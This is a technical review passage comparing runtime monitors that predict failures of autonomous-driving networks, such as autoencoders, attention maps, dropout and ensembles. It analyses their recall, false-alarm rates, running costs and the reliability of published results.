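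The ThirdEye paper gives no running times. Stocco and colleagues argue that their method is more efficient than techniques that examine a network's layers, because it only retrieves gradients "during a normal feedforward pass". This leaves out the backward passes and the 20 copies. They also warn that uncertainty quantification, which estimates a network's uncertainty from the spread of several predictions for the same input, may be too slow for real-time use. Two years later, Stocco, Tonella and Ruben Grewal tested uncertainty quantification, and its fastest version was about a hundred times faster than ThirdEye.

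### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Grewal and colleagues compared two ways of getting several predictions for one image. Both use the variance of the predicted steering angles as the score:

u(x) = (1/N) · Σ (fₙ(x) − f̄(x))²

Here fₙ(x) is the nth prediction for image x, f̄(x) is the average of all N predictions, and the sum runs over n. Five predictions of 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0° and 2.0° have a variance of 0.004. Predictions of −4°, 1°, 3°, 6° and 4° have the same average, 2°, but a variance of 11.6. A car steering by the average would steer the same way in both cases, so only the variance shows that the network is less certain in the second.

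Monte Carlo dropout gets its predictions from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses a different random selection of units and gives a slightly different steering angle.

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Training pushes each network's prediction towards the human driver's steering angle on those images, so the predictions should be similar on a familiar road, but they may differ on a snowy road if the training images contained no snow.

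Grewal and colleagues inserted a dropout layer between every two layers of DAVE-2. They tried dropout rates from 5% to 35%, with 2 to 128 passes per image. Networks with rates above 40% couldn't complete a lap. They also trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members. They kept only networks that could drive several sunny laps without failing.

### How many failures each method predicted

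The test reused the drives and warning times from the ThirdEye study. It again took the highest score in each window and applied a Gamma threshold. The table shows averages over the three warning times. ThirdEye used the HD score.

| Monitor | Target false alarm rate | Recall, severe weather | Recall, milder weather | Recall, mutants | Average recall | Average precision | Average F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
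| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 96% | 83% | 95% | 92% | 37% | 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 100% | 89% | 92% | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 92% | 95% | 96% | 79% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 95% | 84% | 57% | 79% | 60% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 94% | 75% | 95% | 88% | 24% | 66% |

Grewal and colleagues claim that uncertainty quantification detected 6–15% more failures than the two older tools. These figures are percentage-point differences in recall between the 50-network ensemble (94%) and ThirdEye (88%) and SelfOracle (79%). Monte Carlo dropout hardly improved on SelfOracle's F3, and doubling the passes from 64 to 128 raised its F3 only from 73% to 74%.

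The claimed F3 of 94% also comes from the ensemble of 50. The paper's introduction attributes it to a "relatively constrained configuration" that can run in real time, but its discussion section says that 50 networks may be impractical in a car. The ensemble of five reached 90%, still well ahead of both older tools.

According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. That is true of the ensemble of five on the mutants, where its precision was 100%, but in severe weather its precision was only 42%, or about 1.4 false alarms for every failure it predicted. This is surprising because the threshold was meant to flag only one nominal window in a thousand. Either the Gamma curve fitted poorly at that threshold, or some of the false alarms came from bad weather rather than nominal laps.

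The large gaps in precision partly reflect the thresholds. An ensemble allowed to exceed its threshold in 0.1% of nominal windows should raise far fewer false alarms than ThirdEye at 5%. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall, yet the ensembles still predicted more failures. A stricter threshold would not have improved ThirdEye's F3, because Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at the setting where it scored best. Their ensembles evidently separated the windows before failures from nominal driving better than the attention maps.

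### The order of SelfOracle and ThirdEye reversed

The ThirdEye paper reports F3 scores of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, but recomputing them from its published precision and recall gives about 86% and 71%. On the same drives, Grewal and colleagues found that SelfOracle scored higher, at 75% to ThirdEye's 66%.

| Monitor and benchmark | Precision, 2022 | Precision, 2024 | Recall, 2022 | Recall, 2024 |
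|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, severe weather | 23% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| SelfOracle, milder weather | 23% | 44% | 98% | 84% |
| SelfOracle, mutants | 48% | 65% | 74% | 57% |
| ThirdEye, severe weather | 30% | 19% | 100% | 94% |
| ThirdEye, milder weather | 34% | 12% | 96% | 75% |
| ThirdEye, mutants | 69% | 43% | 100% | 95% |

SelfOracle's target false alarm rate dropped from 5% in 2022 to 1% in 2024. A higher threshold can explain why its precision rose on all three benchmarks and its recall fell on two of them, but not why its recall in severe weather rose from 87% to 95%, because raising the threshold alone can't add alarms.

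Grewal and colleagues also adjusted the windows to match the actual frame rate of each drive. The ThirdEye study had counted 15 frames as one second of driving in every recording, although the machines ran the simulator at different speeds. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment changed the results for both older tools. It is the most likely reason ThirdEye did worse, since its target rate stayed at 5%. The number of failures also fell from 349 to 265, and they don't explain why.

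The 2024 figures are more trustworthy than the earlier ones because their windows are more consistent. But the ranking of the two monitors reversed when researchers corrected the length of a second and changed one threshold, so it is not a firm basis for choosing between them. ThirdEye had higher recall on the mutants in both studies. In 2024 its recall was 95%, against 57% for the other monitor, and three seconds before a failure it was 91% against 41%.

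### Time and memory

Grewal and colleagues timed all four methods on 11,031 images from two sunny laps. They ran the methods on an eight-core desktop processor, the AMD Ryzen 7 3800XT, and did not use the machine's graphics card.

| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms | Not reported |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms | 0.64 GB |
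| Monte Carlo dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms | Not reported |
| ThirdEye | About 260 ms | 7.3 GB |

The ThirdEye time of 260 ms per image is an estimate. It assumes that the paper's description of ThirdEye as 105 times slower than deep ensembles refers to the ensemble of five. At that speed, ThirdEye could process about four frames per second, while the simulator produces at least ten.

ThirdEye is much slower than the amount of arithmetic suggests. Going from 32 to 128 dropout passes added 33 ms, or about 0.35 ms per extra pass. At that rate, ThirdEye's 40 or so passes should take about 14 ms. Dropout ran its passes in parallel, and ThirdEye may have processed its noisy copies less efficiently or spent time on steps such as building and storing the maps. A rewritten version might run several times faster, so the measurement is better evidence about the published program than about attention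 maps in general.

Until someone writes a faster version, a designer could run ThirdEye on every third frame. The designer would then have to set the HD threshold using maps three frames apart, because attention normally changes more over three frames than over one.

SelfOracle's running time of 12.8 ms is about four times the 3 ms reported in its original paper. Running without a graphics card could explain the difference, but the hardware used in the original paper is uncertain. Both times are short enough to keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second.

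The memory figures look less reliable. SelfOracle's 27.6 GB would nearly fill the test machine's 32 GB, yet its autoencoder is a small network that handles one image at a time. Dividing 27.6 GB by the 11,031 test images gives 2.5 MB per image, so the test program may have kept all the images in memory at once. A monitor in a car could discard each frame after scoring it. The paper gives a size of about 4.7 MB for each driving network, so 50 of them take up 235 MB. The software that runs them probably uses much of the remaining memory, since dropout needed 635 MB with only one network.

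The ensemble timings also depend on the hardware. All the members ran in parallel on a 16-thread processor, and a smaller computer in a car might have to run them one after another.

DAVE-2 is tiny by current standards, and the ranking could change again with a larger driving network. If a single pass takes most of the car's computing power, the car can't run five copies of the network, let alone ThirdEye's 40 passes. SelfOracle would need the same amount of computation as before, because its autoencoder processes only the camera image.

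### Costs before the car drives

Each method also requires work during development:

| Method | Extra training | Change to the driving network |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | One autoencoder, on camera images | None |
| ThirdEye with HA or HD | None | None, but the monitor needs its gradients |
| ThirdEye with HRL | One autoencoder, on attention maps | None, but the monitor needs its gradients |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The driving network again, if it lacks dropout layers | Dropout layers, left on while driving |
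| Deep ensemble | Several complete driving networks | None to the design |

Dropout creates another problem if the same network both steers and supplies the uncertainty score. Each pass drops random units, so a single prediction is less steady than it would be without dropout. The car can steer by the average of many passes, or engineers can keep a second copy of the network with dropout switched off to do the steering. With an ensemble, they have to decide whether to steer by one member's output or by the average. If they use the average, adding the monitor changes the driving system being monitored.

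A supplier who receives a finished driving network can't easily add an ensemble or dropout. Training more ensemble members requires the original images and steering commands, and adding dropout layers requires retraining the network. ThirdEye can work with the finished network, though it still needs images from nominal driving to set its threshold. This is the strongest practical argument for attention maps, and the timing results don't affect it.

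### Whose uncertainty did the ensembles measure?

Grewal and colleagues call their method white-box and attribute its success to its access to the network's internals. Their experiment doesn't support that explanation, because the ensembles weren't the networks driving the car. The original DAVE-2 or one of its mutants steered during the recordings. Grewal and colleagues then trained new networks and, judging by their description, ran them on the recorded images.

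In the mutant benchmark, the ensembles seem to have consisted of healthy networks that received the mutant's camera images but had no access to the faulty network itself. They were therefore black-box monitors of the mutant, with the same information as SelfOracle, yet the ensemble of five predicted 92% of the mutants' failures and SelfOracle only 57%.

A plausible explanation is that a mutant steers the car into an awkward position before the car leaves the road. Healthy networks may disagree about how to steer out of that position, even though the autoencoder can reconstruct the image. Another advantage of disagreement is that it is based on steering, so an unusual sky won't raise the score if no network in the ensemble uses the sky to steer.

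The same results also give some evidence for monitoring the faulty network directly. Three seconds before a mutant's failure, ThirdEye's recall was 91%, against 81% for the ensemble of five and 87% for the ensemble of ten. One second before failure, all three had a recall of 99% or 100%. A fault may be visible in the network's own behaviour before it has moved the car, while the images other networks receive still look normal. But ThirdEye's target false alarm rate was 50 times higher than the ensembles', which could also explain the earlier warnings.

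The benchmark does not test ensembles as engineers would use them. If engineers chose a bad activation function or trained on wrong labels, every member would have the same fault. The members might then learn the same wrong response to a bend and agree on it, so the variance would stay low as the car left the road. Testing this would require training an ensemble for each mutant, with that mutant's fault in every member.

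### Questioning the network from outside

Some black-box monitors get information about the driving network from its outputs. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes one that alters the camera image in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct steering, runs the driving network again on the altered image, and compares the network's two steering angles.

Mirroring the image, for example, should reverse the steering. If the network steers 5° to the right on the original but only 3° to the left on the mirror image, instead of the expected 5°, the score is 2°. The other alterations (slightly lower brightness, higher contrast, added noise and blur) should leave the angle unchanged. Testers call such rules metamorphic relations and normally use them before a system goes into service.

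Ayerdi and colleagues designed MarMot partly because ThirdEye needs a lot of computation, which they consider a problem for small on-board computers. For each rule, MarMot needs one fast image operation and one extra pass of the driving network, whereas an attention map needs about 40 passes. MarMot also needs no retraining. A network with a memory of earlier frames, such as Chauffeur, would need a separate memory for the altered images.

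Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small physical car and on simulator recordings from earlier studies. In their best results, it identified 100% of internal anomalies (faults such as training on wrong labels) on the physical car and 88% in simulation. For external anomalies such as fog, the figures were 65% and 54%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with ThirdEye's recall because Ayerdi and colleagues set thresholds differently, using the highest score in the training data after finding that no standard curve fitted some monitors' scores.

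MarMot's results weaken the ThirdEye paper's claim that black-box monitors cannot capture failures caused by faulty training. That limitation applies to SelfOracle, which never uses the driving network, but not to a monitor that can query it. An attention map describes how the network's output responds to changes in its input. A monitor without internal access could approximate the plain gradient by changing one number in the image at a time, which for DAVE-2 would take 39,600 extra passes per frame. Internal access makes the map practical to compute, but the information in it comes from the network's input and output.

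### Testing internal access against a strong alternative

Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor gains anything from a network's internals. For each of two networks, the lane mapper LaneSegNet and the path planner VAD, they trained a probe, a small network that uses labelled examples to learn to predict errors from internal features. They then trained similar monitors without internal features.

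For LaneSegNet, an error meant the predicted lane lines were on average more than 0.5 m from the true ones. The outside monitor received 167 numbers describing the predicted map, such as the lengths and curvature of the lanes and the network's confidence in them. For VAD, an error meant the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds. The outside monitor received 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

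| Error to predict | Internal features only | No internal features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lane lines off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path off by more than 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: planned path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

The numbers are AUC-ROC values. The monitors without internal access scored higher on three of the four tasks and about the same on the fourth. Adding the internal features to these monitors produced no statistically clear improvement.

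The 2 m test may favour the outside monitor, because the planned path is part of both the monitor's input and the definition of the error. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two tasks. The labels for those tasks depend on road boundaries and other road users, which weren't in the outside monitor's input. The boundary task most resembles the road departures in the Udacity tests, though no car drove the planned paths.

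Whether access to VAD's internals appeared to help depended on which outside monitor the probe was compared with. On a combined measure of path errors and collisions, the probe on those internals scored 0.844. It beat a monitor given only the car's motion and the command (0.753) and one given only the planned path and the command (0.815), but not one given all three inputs (0.900).

This result exposes a weakness in ThirdEye's evaluation. Stocco and colleagues compared ThirdEye only with SelfOracle, which doesn't receive the car's steering angle or speed. ThirdEye's lead on the mutants shows that information from the driving network is useful, but not that a monitor needs access to the network's internals to get it. At the bend that the mutant missed, a monitor that received both the image and the steering angle might have detected the mismatch between them without an attention map.

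Advani and colleagues' results don't refute ThirdEye's premise, however. Their probes were trained on labelled errors, while ThirdEye learns only from nominal driving, and a feature that adds nothing to a supervised monitor could still be a good novelty signal. The probes also used the networks' internal activations, not gradients with respect to the pixels. DAVE-2 outputs a single angle, which reveals far less than VAD's planned path or LaneSegNet's map, so its internals may hold more information that the output lacks. Mohseni and colleagues found that, in gentle driving, attention maps predicted PilotNet's steering errors better than camera images did, but they too compared the maps with images and not with a monitor given the steering output.

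A direct test would be to train two monitors on nominal laps, one using the image, the speed and the last few steering angles, and the other using the same inputs plus the attention map, then run both on the mutants. If the second monitor predicted no more failures at the same false alarm rate, there would be no reason to process the 20 noisy copies.

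## False alarms: unusual images in which the car drives safely

SelfOracle and ThirdEye both measure unfamiliarity, but driving networks can often handle scenes that were missing from their training data. If such a scene pushes the score over the threshold, the driver gets a false alarm.

### Light rain that the car can handle

Suppose DAVE-2, trained only in sunshine, drives a lap in light rain and stays on the road. The lane edges are still visible, so the steering hardly changes. But the autoencoder can't reconstruct the raindrops, so its error rises.

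The rain strength at which the score crosses the alarm threshold can differ from the strength at which the car leaves the road. Training on sunny laps does not bring these two values closer together. Suppose the score crosses its threshold at 2,000 particles per second and the car fails at 6,000. At any strength in between, the alarm is on while the car drives safely. If the two values were swapped, the car would leave the road without a warning in that range.

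An alarm that starts before the rain is heavy enough to cause a failure is useful when the rain is getting heavier. Suppose the alarm starts at a rain intensity of 2,000 and the car fails at 6,000. If the rain built up steadily over half of the 60-second weather loop in the SelfOracle tests, the driver would have about 12 seconds of warning. But if the rain stayed at 4,000, the alarm would be on for the whole journey and no failure would follow. The images at 4,000 look the same in both cases, so a score based on about a second of images can't distinguish them.

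How strong a disturbance the car can handle also depends on the road. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2022) show DAVE-2 taking a right-hand bend at 30 mph in sunshine and leaving the road at the same bend in rain. On a straight road, the same rain might do no harm, but it would still raise the reconstruction error.

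The attention map is more directly related to steering than reconstruction error is, but ThirdEye also compares it only with nominal driving. If rain hides the left kerb, the network may rely more on the right one and still steer correctly. The map would then look unusual even though the car was driving safely. Moving raindrops could also make the map change from frame to frame, which would raise ThirdEye's HD score.

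### Why the monitor generalises less well

Stocco and Tonella attribute such false alarms to the driving network generalising better than the monitor. This is partly because the two networks have different tasks. DAVE-2 can steer without using the sky, but the autoencoder has to reconstruct it.

Their training data can also differ. In Stocco and Tonella's experiments, DAVE-2 trained on ten laps of each track, with many of the images altered, for example by added shadows. The VAE trained on one lap of unaltered images, because Stocco and Tonella did not want it to learn to reconstruct altered ones, so a shadow that DAVE-2 had learned to ignore could be new to the VAE. In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Lohdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) monitored a network that labels the regions of an image. They avoided this difference by training their autoencoder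 on exactly the same data as that network, though the two networks still had different tasks.

False alarms also occur in sunshine. Most frames in a lap show ordinary stretches of road, so a view that appears in only a few frames has little influence on the autoencoder's training and may keep a high reconstruction error. Stocco and Tonella call this class imbalance and consider it the main cause of SelfOracle's false alarms in nominal conditions. They distinguish these rare views from novel ones and anomalies. Novel views are missing from the training data, but the driving network should still handle them, whereas it can't be expected to handle anomalies. Ideally only anomalies would raise an alarm, but the error can be equally high for a rarely seen bridge, light rain and a storm.

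The size of the autoencoder's code matters too. Stocco and Tonella conclude that the two-number code in SelfOracle's VAE was too small to represent all the meaningful differences between the training images.

### How many alarms an hour

An hour of driving contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a false positive rate of 5% produces about 60 false alarms an hour. The table shows the number of alarms at several false positive rates. The last column is based on an assumed rate of one failure every ten hours, or 12,000 windows.

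| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | False alarms per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 600 |
| 4.6% (SelfOracle's VAE on sunny laps, ε = 5%) | 55 | About 550 |
| 0.2% (the same VAE, ε = 1%) | 2.4 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.12 | 1.2 |

This calculation counts every alarm window as a separate alarm, but a monitor in a car could merge neighbouring ones. If an alarm lasted eight windows on average, as the SelfOracle counts suggest for the drives in altered weather or light, 60 alarm windows an hour would become seven or eight alarms, averaging 24 seconds each.

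The number of false alarms per failure depends heavily on how often the car fails. In the SelfOracle drives with altered weather or light, there was a failure window about every two minutes, and the VAE's precision was 28%. If the car failed once in ten hours, and the monitor had the same 77% recall and a false positive rate of 4.6%, only about one alarm in 720 would be right. The F3 score would fall from 0.66 to about 0.014, even though the monitor hadn't changed. A safer driving network would make the ratio worse, because there would be fewer failures but just as many harmless windows.

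The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.008% to give one false alarm per failure. A stricter threshold alone can't achieve that, because SelfOracle predicted almost no failures when ε was below 1%.

At such rates, even a simple warning light would lose much of its value, because a driver who has seen hundreds of false warnings may well ignore a correct one.

### Retraining the monitor on its false alarms

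Stocco and Tonella propose that a monitor keep learning while the car is in use. Their method collects images that raised an alarm while the car was driving well, then retrains the autoencoder to reconstruct them better. The images need no steering labels.

The method judges the driving in one of two ways. The first is lateral deviation, the distance between the car and the centre of the road. The limit was 1.5 metres on two of the Udacity tracks and 0.5 metres on the third, which is narrower. The second is the variance of 128 Monte Carlo dropout predictions. Each frame then falls into one of four groups:

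| | Small deviation or low variance | Large deviation or high variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Likely false alarm, used for retraining | Likely correct alarm, kept apart as an anomaly |
| **No alarm** | Likely safe | Likely missed failure |

On sunny laps, either measure identified just over 90% of the false alarms.

An earlier version of the method retrained the autoencoder on a rebalanced dataset. It removed many of the frames that the autoencoder already reconstructed well and duplicated the likely false alarms. In the paper's worked example, it kept 1,157 of 2,314 ordinary frames and included two copies of each of 26 false alarms, for a total of 1,209 frames.

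The newer version gives each image a weight based on its reconstruction error. In simplified form, retraining minimises:

L = Σ wᵢ · d(xᵢ, g(f(xᵢ)))

Here d is the difference between image xᵢ and its reconstruction, and wᵢ is the image's weight. If the weight equals the original error, an image with three times the error of another counts three times as much. Retraining therefore concentrates on the images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. It starts from the autoencoder's existing parameters and runs for at most 50 passes through the data, half the maximum for the original training.

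The paper is not entirely clear about which data this step used. It describes adding selected images from the field to the training set, but also presents weighting as a method that needs no additional training data. The improvement could therefore come from the new images or from giving more weight to difficult old ones.

Stocco and Tonella tested codes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers. In the next table, false alarms are frames from sunny laps, and recall is the share of failures in rain that the monitor predicted three seconds ahead. All figures are averages over the three tracks and use the weighted method and lateral deviation.

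| Code size and training loss | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, squared error | 156 | 60 | 66% | 72% |
| 4, squared error | 152 | 25 | 81% | 91% |
| 8, squared error | 162 | 6 | 83% | 95% |
| 16, squared error | 154 | 8 | 88% | 95% |
| 16, with the VAE's penalty on unusual codes | 149 | 3 | 73% | 91% |

Selecting images by dropout gave similar recall but left a few more false alarms, for example 11 instead of 3 in the last row. Retraining did not always improve detection. On the Jungle track, the monitor with a two-number code and squared-error loss predicted 36% of failures before retraining and 28% after.

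The drop from 149 false alarms to 3 depends on the threshold. If a test run had 2,700 frames, as in the worked example, 149 false alarms would be 5.5% of them, close to the 5% that the threshold allows by design. Stocco and Tonella kept the same threshold for the test after retraining, although their method is supposed to calculate a new one for the same target rate. With a new threshold, about 5% of nominal frames would exceed it again, and the benefit of retraining would have to be more predicted failures, not fewer false alarms.

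The tests before and after retraining seem to have used different sets of failures, so part of the change in recall may come from the drives rather than the monitor. After retraining, every recall figure for the Jungle track is a multiple of 4%, which fits a test with 25 failures. Before retraining, the figures include 27%, 59%, 63% and 77%, none of which is possible with 25 failures.

Retraining could also damage what the autoencoder had already learned, so Stocco and Tonella measured how much the reconstruction error changed on frames that were originally below the threshold. For the 16-number code with squared-error loss, the average change was 41 with weighting and 48 with rebalancing. The alarm thresholds were between 253 and 326 in the same units. Their measure ignores the sign of the change, so a better reconstruction also counts as damage.

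The experiment used sunny laps both to collect false alarms for retraining and to test the result. It used the rainy drives only to measure how many failures the monitor predicted, so it did not measure false alarms in light rain. The study is therefore evidence that retraining can remove false alarms caused by rare views in sunny weather, but not that it can make a monitor tolerate harmless changes in weather.

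### When retraining hides a danger

Extending the method to light rain would create a new risk that repeated retraining makes the alarm start too late. In the earlier example, rain at 3,000 particles per second sets off the alarm while the car drives well. The method would treat those frames as false alarms and retrain the autoencoder on them. The alarm might then start at 3,500 particles per second instead of 2,000. The next rainy drive would add harmless frames at 4,000, and retraining on them could raise the threshold again. Eventually the alarm might start only at 6,000, when the car is already leaving the road.

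Frames from just before a failure could also enter the training set. Lateral deviation measures only the car's current position, so a car in the middle of the lane can still be two seconds away from missing a bend. If the method labels each frame immediately, it would count an alarm at that moment as false. A designer could reduce this risk by waiting several seconds before accepting each frame and discarding it if a failure follows.

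Stocco and Tonella recognise that training the monitor on conditions the car happens to handle safely may make it less sensitive to similar but dangerous ones. They report no such loss in their experiments, but these could hardly have revealed one, since the retraining frames came from sunny laps.

They suggest keeping an archive of older images so that the autoencoder doesn't adapt only to recent ones. They also say engineers should test each new monitor before it replaces the old one. For the rain problem, that test would need recordings of drives that ended in failure, so that engineers could reject a new monitor if it raised its alarm later than the old one. But the training data for a monitor that learns only from nominal driving doesn't include such recordings.

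### Whether unfamiliarity predicts errors

In *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether unfamiliar images make a network less accurate. They compared three measures of unfamiliarity with the errors of a network that estimates depth, the distance to objects in a camera image.

The first was the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on similar data, which is close to SelfOracle's score. The second was likelihood regret, which compares the probability a VAE assigns to an image with the probability it could assign after adjusting the code distribution to fit that image alone. A large gap suggests that the encoder handled the image poorly. The third, SSD, learns image features without labels and measures how far a new image's features lie from those of familiar images.

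Likelihood regret and SSD separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well and were highly correlated with the depth errors. Reconstruction error did not separate the two groups across all scenarios. These results support the idea that unfamiliarity can predict errors, but suggest that SelfOracle's score may be a poor measure of it. One possible reason is that driving scenes vary much more than the three Udacity tracks, which would raise the reconstruction error even on familiar images.

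A score can correlate strongly with depth error and still raise many false alarms. If both are low in sunshine and high in storms, the overall correlation can be strong even if the score also rises in light rain that leaves the depth estimates accurate. Depth errors also don't always cause driving failures, since a car may steer well despite misjudging the distance to a building beside the road.

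### Features from foundation models

Vision foundation models are large networks trained on huge and varied image collections for use in many tasks. They may describe a scene better than an autoencoder trained on a few laps. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested four of them as monitors: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO.

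Each model turns an image into a list of several hundred to about 1,500 numbers, called features. Keser and colleagues kept the models fixed and fitted a probability distribution to the features of images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Their monitor treats a new image as suspicious if its features are improbable under that distribution. Like SelfOracle, it needs no access to the network it protects and no unusual images to fit the distribution.

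The best overall version used Grounding DINO and a normalizing flow, a network that transforms the features into a standard bell-shaped distribution to calculate their probability. The table gives the share of changed images that this monitor failed to flag when the threshold accepted 95% of unchanged ones, which is a false alarm rate of 5% in familiar conditions.

| Change from familiar conditions | Changed images not flagged |
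|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% |
| Synthetic rain on the lens | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Night | 2% |

The monitor detects dense fog, snow and darkness well. But the test counts a mistake whenever the monitor accepts a changed image, whether or not the change would harm a driving network. If a car can drive safely in light fog, accepting images of it may be the right decision. A monitor that flagged every changed image would get a perfect score in the table, but it would also raise an alarm throughout a safe journey in light fog.

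This problem begins with the definition of a distributional shift, which the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the set of labels stays the same. The definition does not require the network to become less accurate. The survey also notes that most researchers test their monitors by adding artificial disturbances to images, and a disturbance can be harmless.

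Keser and colleagues ran one test that involved errors. They trained three networks on Cityscapes to label the regions of an image, such as road or car, and tested them on street scenes from India. They used the monitor to keep only the most familiar images. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area, with 100 as a perfect score.

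| Indian images kept | mIoU of the ResNet-50 network |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 |

Familiar images produced better results on average, and the other two networks showed the same pattern. But removing the least familiar quarter of the images raised mIoU by only 1.1 points, so many of the removed images were probably not much harder than the rest.

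The usual alarm threshold would be even less helpful here. In a separate test, Keser and colleagues found that the same monitor, when set to accept 95% of the Cityscapes images, flagged practically every Indian image. The alarm would therefore have been on for easy and difficult scenes alike, although the ranking of the scores still partly indicated which scenes were harder.

Foundation-model features may well detect change better than reconstruction error does. But Keser and colleagues did not compare the two scores directly on driving failures, or test how a car would drive in the conditions their images show. So their results don't show that the features separate harmful from harmless change well enough to prevent false alarms in light rain.

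### Setting limits by their effect on driving

Another approach is to set the threshold at the point where the network starts to make errors. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) argues that images are safe to use only up to a measured amount of shift, after which the car should stop or hand control to a person. In one of its examples, excessive brightness in the CARLA simulator makes a driving model's predictions less accurate.

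For light rain, engineers could test the driving network in increasingly heavy rain, find the intensity at which it begins to fail, and set the alarm threshold somewhat below that, much as DeepGuard's designers did. This should prevent many false alarms, but it loses the advantage of learning from nominal driving alone.

One limit may not suit every kind of weather, because fog and rain could produce the same reconstruction error while only one of them makes the car fail. *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning* describes a VAE monitor that can identify which factor in an image has changed. Different parts of its latent code are trained to respond to different factors, such as weather, lighting and traffic density. The paper demonstrates the monitor on an end-to-end driving network in CARLA. Engineers could use it to set separate limits for rain and darkness, but they would first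 have to test the driving network in each condition. For an untested condition, they would have only the limit from nominal driving.

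## Missed failures: familiar images, small objects and misleading maps

SelfOracle and ThirdEye miss a failure when the score stays below the threshold until it is too late to act. This can happen when the scene looks normal, when the autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar image well, or when a hazard fills too little of the image to raise the average error. ThirdEye can also miss a failure when the attention map looks normal but the steering is wrong.

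### Ordinary scenes before a crash

SelfOracle gives the same image the same score whatever the car does next, so it missed the mutant that drove straight on at a sunny bend. More training on sunny roads wouldn't help, because it would only lower the reconstruction error on the images that precede such a failure.

Traffic can cause the same problem even if every network works as designed. Suppose a car moves into the lane just as the vehicle ahead brakes. If the training data contain many lane changes and braking vehicles, each frame looks familiar. The danger comes from distances and closing speeds, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

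Cheng and colleagues simulated two situations of this kind with Apollo to test their monitor, EvoEye. On a highway, six other vehicles changed lanes, overtook and braked. At an intersection without traffic lights, five vehicles turned or crossed. The autoencoder they compared with EvoEye takes software messages as input instead of images, so the experiment doesn't test SelfOracle.

The table gives recall for single frames in the last three seconds before a collision. Each threshold was chosen to target a 5% false positive rate. Time to collision is a simple rule that estimates how soon two vehicles would collide at their current speeds.

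| Monitor | Highway: recall | Highway: AUC-ROC | Intersection: recall | Intersection: AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder baseline | 11.1% | 0.58 | 23.4% | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0% | 0.56 | 35.0% | 0.86 |
| EvoEye, first version | 48.9% | 0.77 | 64.8% | 0.92 |
| EvoEye, after further training | 56.4% | 0.80 | 75.0% | 0.94 |

On the highway, the autoencoder's precision implies that it also flagged about 7% of the safe frames, so its 11% recall is only slightly better than chance. It was still the strongest baseline there, and the first version of EvoEye had 37.8 points more recall. At the intersection, that version's recall was 29.8 points higher than the time-to-collision rule's.

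EvoEye's monitor reads the same messages as the autoencoder. Separate small networks process the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. Another network combines the results over five frames (a quarter of a second) and outputs the risk of a collision within three seconds.

The most important difference is probably that EvoEye trains on labelled collisions. Its training data included 36 collisions in 107 highway runs and 137 in 177 intersection runs, while the autoencoder learned only from collision-free frames. Combining messages from different modules explains little of the highway result. EvoEye's F1 there was 28.3% with perception messages alone and 30.1% with all the messages, compared with 7.5% for the autoencoder.

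EvoEye then searches for driving situations in which its monitor predicts risk poorly. It measures the monitor's error as the average difference between the predicted risk and the correct label, which is 1 shortly before a collision and 0 otherwise. If the error was high on runs similar to an earlier one, EvoEye is more likely to change that run slightly and simulate it again. Otherwise it is more likely to try a new situation from anywhere in the allowed range. It retrains the monitor after every 20 new runs. Six hours of this process raised highway recall from 48.9% to 56.4%, while six hours of random sampling lowered it to 42.6%.

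The same procedure hardly helped the autoencoder. Its F1 fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the intersection. An autoencoder trained only on safe frames can't learn what a dangerous frame looks like from additional collisions.

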